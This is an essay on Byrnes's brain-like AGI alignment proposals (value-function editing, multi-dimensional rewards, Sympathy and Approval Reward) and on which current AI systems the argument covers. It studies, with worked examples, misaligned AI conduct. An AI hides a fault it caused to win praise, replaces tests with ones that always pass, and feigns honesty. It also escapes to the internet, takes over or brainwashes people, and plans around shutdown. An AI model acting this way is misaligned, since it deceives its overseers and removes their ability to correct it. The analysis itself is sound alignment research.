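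Engineers could try to do the same to an AI. They would let it learn until it had a concept such as human flourishing. They would then look for the activity in its network that represents the concept, perhaps by showing it videos and recording which artificial neurons respond when someone says "human flourishing". They would then edit the value function to give this activity a very high score.

Setting a concept's value directly bypasses credit assignment, including the problem of blocking. An engineer who could find a concept that credit assignment had missed, such as "the operator is better off", could raise its value.

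The AI could still do ordinary jobs. Charging its battery might have no value in itself, but the thought of charging the battery in order to help people flourish includes the valued concept. After a few repetitions, charging would gain some value of its own. The planted value therefore has to stay much stronger than the values derived from it, or the AI might eventually decide that it cares more about the means than the end.

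John Wentworth proposed a similar shortcut in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". He assumes that a capable AI will contain a general-purpose search process, which can look for ways to reach any goal it is given, and that the AI will represent the intended goal among its own concepts. Engineers with good enough tools for reading the network would find both and point the search at that goal. Byrnes expects a brain-like AI's source code to keep beliefs and desires separate, whereas Wentworth expects that engineers will have to find the search inside one large learned network.

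Wentworth's main argument for this method is that it would eliminate the inner alignment problem, because designers would set the goal themselves instead of hoping that training produces it. They would still have to choose the right goal. He guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express in the AI's concepts than "human values". He doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

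Some commenters doubt that the AI would contain a search that could be redirected to a new goal. One points out that an AI with a budget of 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It will compare far fewer, and most of the work will go into coming up with those few. Another gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose rules of thumb for spotting winning moves would be of little use if its goal were changed to having as many pawns as possible.

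Wentworth replies that a program can often work out new rules of thumb. In a maze, for example, it can ignore the walls and use straight-line distance as a guide for any start and finish. People also take on new goals all the time. He mentions someone whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and moderating online debates. The first commenter accepts that redirecting the search might work in an AI built this way, but still expects real systems to be more specialised.

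This objection matters less for Byrnes's version, because engineers can edit a brain-like agent's value function. But the agent's Thought Generator would have learned which ideas to propose under the old values, and editing the value function would not undo that learning.

Finding the right concept is also difficult. The neurons that respond to the words "human flourishing" might represent someone in a video saying them. Byrnes would have engineers check when else those neurons were active and what they connected to. This would be harder for a concept such as "I am being sincerely helpful", because engineers would have to identify when the AI was being sincere, and an AI that was only pretending would behave the same way. They would also have to make the edit after the AI understood the concept but before it was willing and able to stop them, and Byrnes can only hope that such a period exists.

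By August 2025, when he wrote *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes had become more pessimistic about the plan because the planted concept could change meaning as the AI learned. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he adds that he doesn't know how to make an AI single-mindedly pursue a complicated goal described in ordinary language, such as what people would want if they knew more.

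He has some ideas for installing simpler goals, but such goals would be dangerous if the AI cared about nothing else. An AI that wanted people to be pleased with its answer today would tell them what they wanted to hear. If it wanted them to be pleased in the long run, it might try to take over the world and brainwash them.

### One value function for each drive

Another of Byrnes's proposals leaves the values to training but makes them easier to read and adjust. *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* (2021) starts from the idea that reward is usually a sum of different components. A person gets some reward from eating when hungry and some from learning that someone they respect likes them. An ordinary value function forecasts only the total. Byrnes would have the agent learn a separate forecast for each component and add them up when comparing plans. The agent should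 make the same choices as it would with an ordinary value function until the designers change something.

Suppose an AI that maintains machines gets one reward for working machines and another for praise from its operator. It finds a fault that it caused itself, and its two value functions give these forecasts:

| Plan | Working machines | Praise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the fault | 4 | 2 | 6 |
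| Hide the fault | 1 | 6 | 7 |

The AI hides the fault. The designers can see that hiding is attractive because of the praise, whereas a single value function would have shown only the totals. If they halve the weight on praise, reporting scores 4 + 1 = 5 and hiding scores 1 + 3 = 4, so the AI will report the next fault. They could instead score each plan by its lowest forecast rather than the sum, so that a high forecast from one drive can't make up for a low one from another. Reporting would then score 2 and hiding 1.

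With a single value function, the designers could only change the reward and wait for the AI's estimates to adjust. Suppose they stopped rewarding praise and the learning rate was 0.1. Each time the AI hid a fault, its estimate for hiding would move a tenth of the way towards 1, and each time it reported one, its estimate for reporting would move a tenth of the way towards 4. If it always chose the plan with the higher estimate, it would hide seven more faults, the last on the thirtieth occasion. With separate forecasts, the designers could set the weight on praise to 0, and the AI would hide no more faults.

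Byrnes thinks people would also adjust slowly if they suddenly stopped enjoying other people's admiration. They might soon give up telling jokes, but could take much longer to stop watching football if they had never realised they watched it to fit in. He argues that an AGI's motives should respond to its designers as quickly as a car's wheels respond to the steering wheel.

Byrnes estimates that making separate forecasts would add a few percent to the computation required, and he later concluded that the brain's Thought Assessors do much the same thing. A commenter pointed out that machine learning already had a similar method, successor features, which predicts several aspects of the future separately so that an agent can apply new weights to them.

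The new weights would not immediately change which ideas the AI comes up with. It would still think of hiding faults, and might sometimes hide them out of habit without evaluating the idea. Byrnes expects this to matter little for safety, because an AI would almost certainly use its value function when working out a clever new plan. Another problem is that TD learning forecasts rewards by assuming the agent will keep behaving as it has. A large change in the weights would change the agent's behaviour, so its forecasts for long plans could be wrong until it had learned from the new behaviour.

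The readings are learned estimates, only as reliable as the predictors that produce them. If the reward for working machines came from a log that counted every machine without a reported fault as working, the forecast for working machines might be 6 for hiding the fault and 3 for reporting it. The AI would seem to the designers to care about good maintenance, and reducing the weight on praise would not stop it from hiding faults.

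Even a correct reading shows only which reward the AI expects, not how it plans to get it. For example, the forecast for praise could be high whether the AI plans to do good work or to flatter people. The predictors are also most likely to be wrong about plans unlike any they have learned from, which is when designers most need to know why the AI likes a plan.

### Rewards that depend on thoughts

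The log is an example of what Byrnes calls a "behaviorist" reward, which depends only on what the agent does and what happens in the world. A "non-behaviorist" reward also depends on what the agent is thinking. Byrnes argues that a behaviorist reward function will eventually lead an AI to scheme, because undetected lies go unpunished. He thinks designers who use reinforcement learning need non-behaviorist rewards to avoid this, but that such rewards are not enough on their own. For example, a curiosity drive is non-behaviorist, and he expects it to make misalignment worse.

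Byrnes's main evidence that thought-dependent rewards can help is human compassion, which he illustrates with a thought experiment. An all-powerful being called Omega offers to permanently protect 100,000 people from HIV if Byrnes presses a button that will put an annoying speck of dust in the eye of one intelligent alien. The alien lives too far away for its world and ours ever to affect each other, and nobody will ever know about the deal. Byrnes would press the button.

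Omega comes back each day with a worse offer. On the tenth day, pressing the button would vaporise a planet of billions of happy aliens, and in return Byrnes's spouse would get a small bubble tea. He would refuse, even though nobody would know.

Byrnes compares this with an AI in a laboratory that breaks a minor rule, gets away with it and benefits. As this keeps happening, the AI comes to like breaking rules when nobody will notice, and it may eventually copy itself onto the internet and gather power. Both Byrnes and the AI face increasingly harmful options with no outside punishment, but only the AI learns to accept them.

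According to Byrnes, the difference is that pressing the button would make him feel bad. His innate reward function responds to the thought of the aliens suffering as immediately as it would to a stubbed toe. The AI's reward function responds only to what its supervisors detect, so it would not penalize a crime that stays secret.

In his account, the brain sets this up with hardwired detectors for things like faces, voices and certain kinds of touch. When they detect another person, they train a predictor to recognise thoughts about people. The predictor can then respond to the thought of someone who isn't present, and even to aliens that have no faces and communicate by gurgling.

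Byrnes's later correction, that halting updates does not by itself produce kindness, also applies here. The important feature of the Omega case is that the reward depends on whether he believes the aliens are happy. If an AI already enjoyed secretly breaking rules, halting the updates would only preserve that enjoyment.

One commenter suspects that at least 1 to 5 percent of people would keep pressing the button. The commenter thinks people behave well largely because they depend on one another and because the police catch many of those who behave badly. Byrnes agrees, and says he uses human kindness only to show that such motives are possible. The human example is therefore less reassuring for designers, who would need to know why some people would press the button and others would refuse.

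### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Byrnes currently proposes adapting two human drives. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that they are suffering. Approval Reward works the same way when the friend's feelings are about you, so it is pleasant to think that they admire you and unpleasant to think that they despise you.

Toward enemies, the same circuits work in reverse and produce spite and a wish to pick fights. Byrnes would leave these motives out of an AI by having it treat everyone as a friend. He worries slightly that this could interfere with its understanding of other people, because in his model people understand an emotion partly by briefly simulating it.

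Sympathy Reward alone would be dangerous, because an AI that only wanted people to feel good might keep everyone on heroin. Approval Reward is supposed to prevent this by making the AI take pride in seeing itself as honest and respectful of what others want.

People can feel pride without an audience, because they enjoy imagining how someone they admire would see them. Byrnes points out that the admired figure can even be a cartoon character. A person who wants to be worthy of the character's respect has no reason to brainwash the character into liking them, because it doesn't exist. Byrnes hopes an AI could similarly care about being honest, and not only about the results of seeming honest.

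The two drives have to be in balance. Byrnes argues that very strong Sympathy Reward would produce the heroin outcome and extremely weak Sympathy Reward would do nothing, so somewhere in between there should be a range where it matters without overwhelming everything else. He admits that the argument is not airtight and that nobody knows the right setting. Some invented forecasts show how the range could disappear:

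| Plan | Sympathy | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Help people live as they choose | 5 | 5 |
| Leave people alone | 0 | 6 |
| Force everyone into bliss | 100 | −50 |

If the designers multiply the sympathy score by a weight before adding it to the approval score, the AI will help people for any weight between 0.2 and about 0.58. Below 0.2 it will leave them alone, and above about 0.58 it will force them into bliss. If it then invents a way to make people ten times as blissful, with a sympathy score of 1,000 and the same approval score, it will force people into bliss for any weight above about 0.056, and no weight will make it choose to help. Some weight would still make it help only if it also found the more extreme plan much more shameful.

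### What could go wrong with human-like drives

Byrnes warns in his 2026 notes that the AI might care about the wrong beings. It could be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or devote resources to the welfare of teddy bears. He leans towards making it care specifically about people, who could then ask it to treat animals well. Engineers could use existing speech detection to help it identify people. Even if it identifies them correctly, an AI with Sympathy Reward could learn to shut out their suffering, as people often do, because it feels better not to think about it.

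Another worry is that good behaviour depends on some risk of getting caught, and an AI far more capable than the people around it would face almost none. Byrnes takes this seriously because when he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. But he worries about getting caught even when the other person wouldn't much mind the lie, and it hardly bothers him to annoy someone with an opinion he is sure of. He concludes that his real motive is pride in being honest and correct. He thinks such motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in a certain kind of setup.

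Even a sincerely proud AI that wanted people to feel as much pleasure as possible, and also wanted to respect social norms, might gradually shift those norms until people accepted the heroin. Byrnes again answers that the AI could foresee this pattern and object to it. He now considers this failure possible but not inevitable, and whether it happens depends on the same balance between the drives.

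Designers would also have to make the AI proud of the right things. Byrnes describes two ways a man might become a proud wine connoisseur. His friends and favourite celebrities might love wine, so he becomes a connoisseur to win their approval. Or he might already love wine, come to admire others who share his enthusiasm, and then feel proud of being like them.

Byrnes prefers the second route for an AI, because an AI that starts by seeking approval is likely to learn to seem honest. He would give it an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding, hoping these would develop into pride in being truthful and clear with others. The result would be a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI", which would study the dangers of advanced AI and tell people what it found, even if they didn't want to hear it.

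He says he is still unsure how liking something turns into pride, and that the idea resembles his own temperament. He expects the plan to fail but thinks the alternatives are worse. An AI could love understanding things and still keep its discoveries to itself, so the plan depends heavily on the step he is least sure about.

To build the drives, engineers would need to find the AI's concepts of human emotions and connect them to the reward function. They might have the AI watch many videos, then search its network for these concepts. Sympathy Reward could begin with the videos, but Approval Reward would need conversations with people who reacted to the AI itself. Engineers could use video classifiers to choose whose approval counts. But nobody has a complete model of human emotions. The labels also raise the earlier dilemma about whether the AI's learned reactions should keep updating.

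### How much morality comes from culture

The commenter who appealed to the history of slavery argues that this programme puts too much weight on innate drives. They point to Claude Opus, an AI model from Anthropic that reasons in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral questions. Its moral intuitions must come from some mixture of human writing and later training. The commenter would rather have a being with Claude's morality rule the world than a randomly chosen person. They propose training an AI's value function on the best moral ideas in human culture until the AI feels them as strongly as people feel their instincts.

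Byrnes replies that people learn from culture because their innate drives make them want to, which is why they mostly copy those they admire. An AI without such drives could understand a moral tradition perfectly without caring about it. He also thinks even unusual moral movements draw on innate feelings, as concern for distant strangers does on compassion. No movement campaigns about whether trees have an odd or even number of leaves.

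This reply explains why learning about morality isn't enough to make an agent moral, but it doesn't show that the agent needs drives resembling compassion. A drive to adopt the values of people it admires might also work, though the result would depend heavily on whom it admired.

Another commenter compares alignment to raising a child, with the reward function as only the starting point. Byrnes agrees that an agent's reward function and training environment both shape its goals, and that designers need to plan them together. But he thinks no environment can make up for a bad enough reward function. He cites the finding that identical twins have similar personalities even if they grow up in different families, though he accepts that a twin of Nelson Mandela who had spent his whole life among the Yanomami people of the Amazon would probably have had quite different goals. The twin studies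 compare people with much the same innate drives, so they can't show how upbringing would affect an AI with very different ones.

### A reward function that users can adjust

In their 2025 preprint *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton suggest adapting the reward to each user. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and output a reward. It might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps for a user who wanted to get fit, or use exam results for one who wanted to learn Spanish. The user could then say how satisfied they were, and this feedback would adjust the network. Byrnes quotes the proposal in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*.

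This approach is appealing because a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of learning from other measurements. In a podcast, Silver illustrated the safety benefit with the story of an AI that covers the world in paperclips because someone told it to make as many as possible. He said a system that understood people's distress could change its reward as soon as the paperclips began to bother them. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that getting this right would take an enormous amount of research.

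Byrnes replies that an AI can exploit every measurement on the list. It could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, force the user to exercise on pain of death, or bribe the Spanish examiner. User feedback doesn't solve the problem, because the AI could force the user to say they were satisfied. Byrnes also imagines a system that chooses among reward functions by setting 100 different weights. If every setting is dangerous, he says, choosing cleverly among them won't help.

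His examples show that the proposal needs at least one safe combination of measurements, which Silver and Sutton don't identify. The examples don't prove that every combination is dangerous, and if someone found a range of safe ones, adjusting the reward within that range could be very useful.

Feedback works well for today's agents because designers can watch for bad behaviour, switch the agent off and change the reward. Byrnes expects this to fail once an AI can anticipate intervention and plan around it. The AI might then behave well until nobody could stop it. Designers could limit it to short-term goals, such as improving someone's fitness over the next hour, but this would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

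Changing the reward function also doesn't change the learned values right away. If the user complained about the paperclips, the reward function might change immediately, but an ordinary value function would keep assigning high value to paperclips until new rewards had retrained it. Separate value functions could shorten the delay if the user only wanted to change the weights on existing rewards, but the value function for a new kind of reward would still need training.

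### Extra modules for LeCun's design

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) proposes changes to LeCun's architecture in response to Byrnes's criticism. H-JEPA is the layered world model at the centre of that architecture. The main addition is an "Altruism Controller", which would track how much each plan's score depends on helping people and how much on practical matters such as power and resources.

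What counts as normal would depend on the kind of plan. A robot opening a kitchen cabinet would mostly be trying to save energy or find a knife, but its plan for the day should mostly depend on keeping people happy. If practical matters dominated the day's plan, the controller would make the robot reconsider at a higher level or change the settings of the module that proposes actions. The proposal also adds critics that would check plans against human standards in ethics, psychology, the theory of knowledge and other fields.

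The 2023 proposal acknowledges that the controller could fail, that the robot could tamper with it, and that people disagree about ethics and the other fields. A commenter objected that the description was too vague to turn into code. The commenter would have no idea what program to write even if only one person's judgment mattered and she was sure she could tell whether a plan met the standards of philosophy or physics. The reply was to propose training the agent on the outputs of an "exemplary actor" based on a language model. Those outputs would provide examples to learn from, but the critics would still have to generalize to plans unlike any the model had produced.

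The controller would help most against an AI that openly put resources ahead of people. It would do little about Byrnes's example of an AI that drugs people so that they keep thanking it, because the controller would score that plan as unusually altruistic.

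## Which AI systems the argument applies to

Most of the AI that people use today does not work like LeCun's robot or Byrnes's model of the brain. The argument about learned values applies in full only to a system that meets three conditions:

1. It has a fixed reward function.
2. It has a separate value function, learned from the rewards, that helps it choose what to do.
3. Its value function keeps learning while people are using the system.

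An agent that meets the first two conditions can turn down a plan that would bring it a lot of reward. The third condition raises the question of whether reward should keep correcting the agent's values. An agent that stops learning on release won't drift afterwards, but it will also keep any mistakes it has learned.

| System | Fixed reward function | Separate value function helps choose | Value learning continues in use |
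|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, in Byrnes's account | Yes | Yes, though innate circuits can override it | Yes |
| LeCun's design | Partly: fixed terms with adjustable weights | Yes, alongside the intrinsic cost | Yes |
| MuZero family | Yes | Yes, during search | Usually not |
| TD-MPC family | Yes | Yes, during planning | Usually not |
| Dreamer family | Yes | No, only in training | Usually not |
| Language models trained with a critic | Usually, within one training run | No, only in training | No |
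| Language models trained with GRPO | Usually, within one training run | No, they have none | No |

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes expects powerful future agents to have more in common with MuZero than with language models. MuZero simulates sequences of moves in its learned world-model and uses a value network to score the position at the end of each sequence. Successors such as EfficientZero V2 (2024) also search with a value network.

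TD-MPC2 (2023), which controls simulated robots, relies on its critic even more, because it normally plans only three steps ahead. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a steady reward, the critic supplies 0.99³, or 97 percent, of a plan's score. Both families also use a learned network to predict the reward at each planned step, so they don't use the designers' reward function directly when choosing actions.

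The Dreamer agents also have a world-model and a critic, but DreamerV3 (2023) and Dreamer 4 (2025) use the critic only to train an actor on imagined experience. The actor then picks actions without using the critic, much like the fast mode of LeCun's agent.

These agents mostly play games and control robots, and none of them could plan an escape from its developers. They are evidence that engineers can build the mechanism, but not that it leads to the behaviour Byrnes fears.

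### What happens to a language model's critic

During pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of human writing. Developers then train it further with reinforcement learning. The reward may come from a model of human preferences, an automatic test of the answer, or another language model that compares the answer with written principles.

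One common method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a critic alongside the language model. The critic estimates from an unfinished answer how much reward the finished one will get. Suppose its estimate is 0.6 halfway through a maths solution and falls to 0.2 after the next step. With no discounting and no reward yet, the TD error is −0.4, which tends to make the model less likely to repeat that step. Developers normally discard the critic after training.

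Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has no critic at all. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the method compares their rewards:

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation

Suppose two answers out of eight are correct, and a correct answer earns 1. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is about +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all eight answers are correct, they all score exactly the average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

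The group average serves as a value estimate. This fits Fox and Loewenstein's argument that such methods need value to learn but not to act. But the average describes only these eight answers, and the model does not use it later.

Developers can keep a critic after training. In 2023, Jiacheng Liu and colleagues proposed using the critic from PPO to guide a search through possible continuations of a text. AlphaProof, a theorem prover from Google DeepMind, searches for proofs using a learned value estimate, and can keep training on variants of a hard problem while trying to solve it. The argument about learned values fits these systems much better than it fits an ordinary chatbot.

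### What carries over to language models

The problem of ambiguous rewards arises whether or not the training method uses a critic. Byrnes mentions a reward function that gives an AI points when its code passes a set of tests. The AI can earn the points by writing code that works or by replacing the tests with ones that always pass.

GRPO can also misplace credit, though in a different way. Suppose one of the two correct answers contains two mistakes that cancel out. GRPO gives both mistakes the same +1.73 as the sound steps. Over many questions, most mistakes will appear more often in wrong answers, so training will discourage them. A harmless habit that often appears in correct answers may last much longer. Byrnes's rule that credit goes to the active thought doesn't apply directly, because the reward changes the model's tendency to write certain tokens. GRPO is closer to Turner's account,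 in which reward strengthens whatever computations led to it.

A language model can use what it has learned to judge a plan before any reward arrives, for example by writing that the plan is too risky and then dropping it. But the same network proposes and judges the plan, so designers have no separate value function to edit and no set of forecasts to reweight. In Byrnes's proposals, they could do both.

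Inner alignment, in Byrnes's sense, is also hard to define for such a model. In a brain-like agent, one can compare the value the agent assigns to a plan with the reward the plan would bring, but a language model's statement that a plan is risky need not be a prediction of reward.

A model that writes a single answer also does not search for whatever a critic overrates most. However, if developers have the model write a thousand answers and use a learned scorer to pick the best, the selection favors answers that the scorer overrates.

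A deployed language model's parameters normally stay the same until its developers release a new version, so they can test the model that people will use. A brain-like AGI would keep changing after the tests. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes asks whether its developers would have to keep pausing it to re-examine its desires, and whether they would then lose to a less careful company that let its AGI run without pauses.

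### Who is building agents closer to the description

Byrnes estimated in 2025 that over 90 percent of researchers working on AGI safety and alignment focused on language models. Several well-known AI researchers now work on something other than language models.

Sutton's plans match the three conditions most closely. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab in Toronto, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. Sutton's abstract for NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* describes a model-based reinforcement learning agent in which every component learns continually. The agent learns a value function for reward, and also creates its own subproblems and learns to solve them. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton objects to the term "continual learning" because he thinks all learning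 is continual.

BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports, citing the lab's website, that the lab's algorithms learn without storing or replaying data. This saves computation, but it could make the order of an agent's experiences matter more, because the agent would not replay old rewards when new ones changed its values.

Silver left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in April 2026 and is committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, the company's investors Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" that discovers all its knowledge through its own experience, with no pretraining.

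Silver and Sutton also discuss safety in the preprint that proposes rewards users can adjust. They accept that people would have fewer chances to intervene if agents acted on their own for long periods, and that agents less dependent on human data could be harder to interpret. But they expect the slowness of real-world experiments to limit the pace of progress, and they suggest that an agent which keeps learning could notice that its behaviour was upsetting people and change it. That requires an agent that already dislikes upsetting people. Otherwise it may notice their distress without caring, just as Byrnes can know what cocaine does without wanting any.

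Silver has also suggested training agents in simulations, where people can watch how they treat others, including less intelligent agents. "We can actually see what kind of behavior emerges from this," he says in *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (2026). Designers could set up situations in which an agent pursuing the intended goal would act differently from one pursuing a substitute, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin in CoinRun. Mistakes would also do much less harm in a simulation. But an agent that is kind to weaker agents because the simulation rewards kindness would look the same as one that cares about them, and a very capable agent might work out that people were watching.

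Sutton's wider views are more contentious. In a 2023 talk, he argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity rather than resist it. Byrnes considers Sutton mistaken rather than malicious, and reports that Sutton denies hoping for human extinction.

According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), LeCun considers language models a dead end and left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs. If AMI's agents follow his 2022 design, their safety guardrails will be part of the intrinsic cost.

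LeCun's recent comments on safety are mostly about engineering. In an interview (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*), he called recent incidents with rogue agents "totally preventable", including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked, and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them.

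A better sandbox would help with almost any agent, including one with bad values, but it would help less once the agent had to act in the outside world to be useful. LeCun's explanation also describes a different failure from the one Byrnes describes. In Byrnes's argument, an agent may pursue something that neither its instructions nor its reward function specified.

Astera, a research institute where Byrnes has held a fellowship, is the most explicit about copying the brain. Astera's *Neuro-AI* calls its approach to human-like AGI "neuroscience-informed" and describes today's leading models as dramatically inefficient compared with the brain. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* (2026), Astera co-founder Jed McCaleb commits more than $1 billion over the coming decade. George came from Google DeepMind and works with Astera's chief scientist, Doris Tsao. Byrnes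 lists George among the people who would probably accept that the cortex learns from scratch.

McCaleb says the goal is "safe, efficient and aligned AGI". Astera's *Neuro & AGI* warns of "a real risk that it could destroy what humans care about" and lists AI safety as one of three efforts, alongside neuroscience and neuro-AI. These statements give a purpose but no method for choosing a reward function. An architecture inspired by the cortex might also supply only the world-model. Whether the argument applies would then depend on what Astera added to motivate the agent.

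### Would language models' good behaviour carry over?

In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes argues that getting language models to follow instructions in a common-sense way would not solve the same problem for brain-like agents, because they are a very different kind of algorithm. Many people see a sign that AI already follows instructions this way in how coding models behave. A model asked to make sure a file has no memory leaks will usually not delete all the code, although that would technically satisfy the request.

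His main reason is that language models imitate differently from brains. When the next letter in the training text is "a", pretraining makes the model more likely to output "a" in that context. The observation turns directly into behaviour, so imitation doesn't require a motive. A brain can't learn this way, because seeing someone move an arm and moving one's own arm involve different signals.

People therefore imitate others only when they have a reason to. Byrnes imagines seeing a man stand in a queue and get ice cream. An observer learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but will join the queue only if they want some. Most people also have innate social drives that make them want to fit in, so they may want to join anyway. An agent without such drives would learn a great deal about human kindness but would not want to be kind.

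Understanding its designers' intentions would not make the agent adopt them. Byrnes borrows an example from Scott Alexander in which aliens arrive, prove that they created humanity, and explain that they meant us to eat our children. We would understand what they intended and still refuse to do it.

Byrnes accepts a language model's kindness as some evidence that it isn't secretly callous, since the model gets its habits from people. For the agents that Silver and Sutton describe, he expects kindness to be a pretence unless someone invents new techniques. He adds that language models have begun to behave more callously as more of their ability has come from reinforcement learning, though in 2025 he described the effect as small.

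The opposing view is that reinforcement learning explains more of language models' good behaviour. Human writing contains cruelty and deceit as well as kindness, so pretraining gives a model many possible ways to behave, and later training selects among them. On this view, developers have already learned something about using rewards to get good behaviour, and some of it should apply to other agents. But language models that learned continuously would also take on more of the problems of brain-like agents.

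A designer could also combine the two approaches. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was first trained to imitate human games and then improved by playing against itself. Dreamer 4 also learns to imitate recorded behaviour before reinforcement learning begins. A brain-like agent could start with a value function trained to copy a language model's judgements, and so inherit some human attitudes before its first reward.

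This would initially get around Byrnes's point about imitation, but reward would then change the copied values, with the risks of over-sculpting. Competition might also push designers to skip the imitation. AlphaGo Zero, which Silver's team published in 2017, learned without any human games and became stronger than AlphaGo. A chatbot's good behaviour is very little evidence of how an agent like Ineffable's, with no pretraining, would behave.

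### Discoveries beyond human knowledge

In the January 2026 revision of *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes also says that imitation makes language models safer but limits them, so that they can't really "figure things out" beyond what people already know, as human societies can. If that were true, developers who wanted an AI that could make discoveries would have to give up the safety that comes from imitation.

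Sutton made a similar claim in June, according to The Decoder. He argued that generative AI can't evaluate its own outputs and so can't make real discoveries.

Results from later in 2026 contradict both claims. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that no human had known how to prove. Alpöge found the proof with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI (November 2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, after a computer had checked every step.

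Alpöge guided the approach, but says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Other results involved less guidance. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each (Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, October 2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026).

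Byrnes has a broader standard that these proofs do not meet. He asks whether an AI could found a company and grow it over several years to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help, or whether a large group of AIs could invent language from nothing. A mathematician can give a model a precise problem and a computer can check the answer, whereas a founder has to work out what to attempt and may wait years to find out whether it was right.

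Here too, language models have improved quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced the measure and reported that the best agent scored 2.5 percent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent at high effort. A freelance project is much smaller than a company, so the broader claim remains open, but relying on it would be risky.

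Byrnes could reply that the new abilities come from reinforcement learning rather than imitation. His account of what imitation can do would then still hold, but language models would have become more like the agents he worries about, and the safety they inherited from human writing might be weakening. If the abilities come mostly from pretraining, he was wrong about its limits, and developers may be able to build models that make discoveries and still have human-like habits.

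The argument about learned values describes what happens if someone builds an agent with a particular structure, so it holds whatever language models can do. If language models could do everything such an agent could, people would have less reason to build one and the argument would matter less in practice, but it would still be true of any they did build. For example, the argument applies to MuZero because it chooses its moves using a learned value function, even though it has never proved a theorem.
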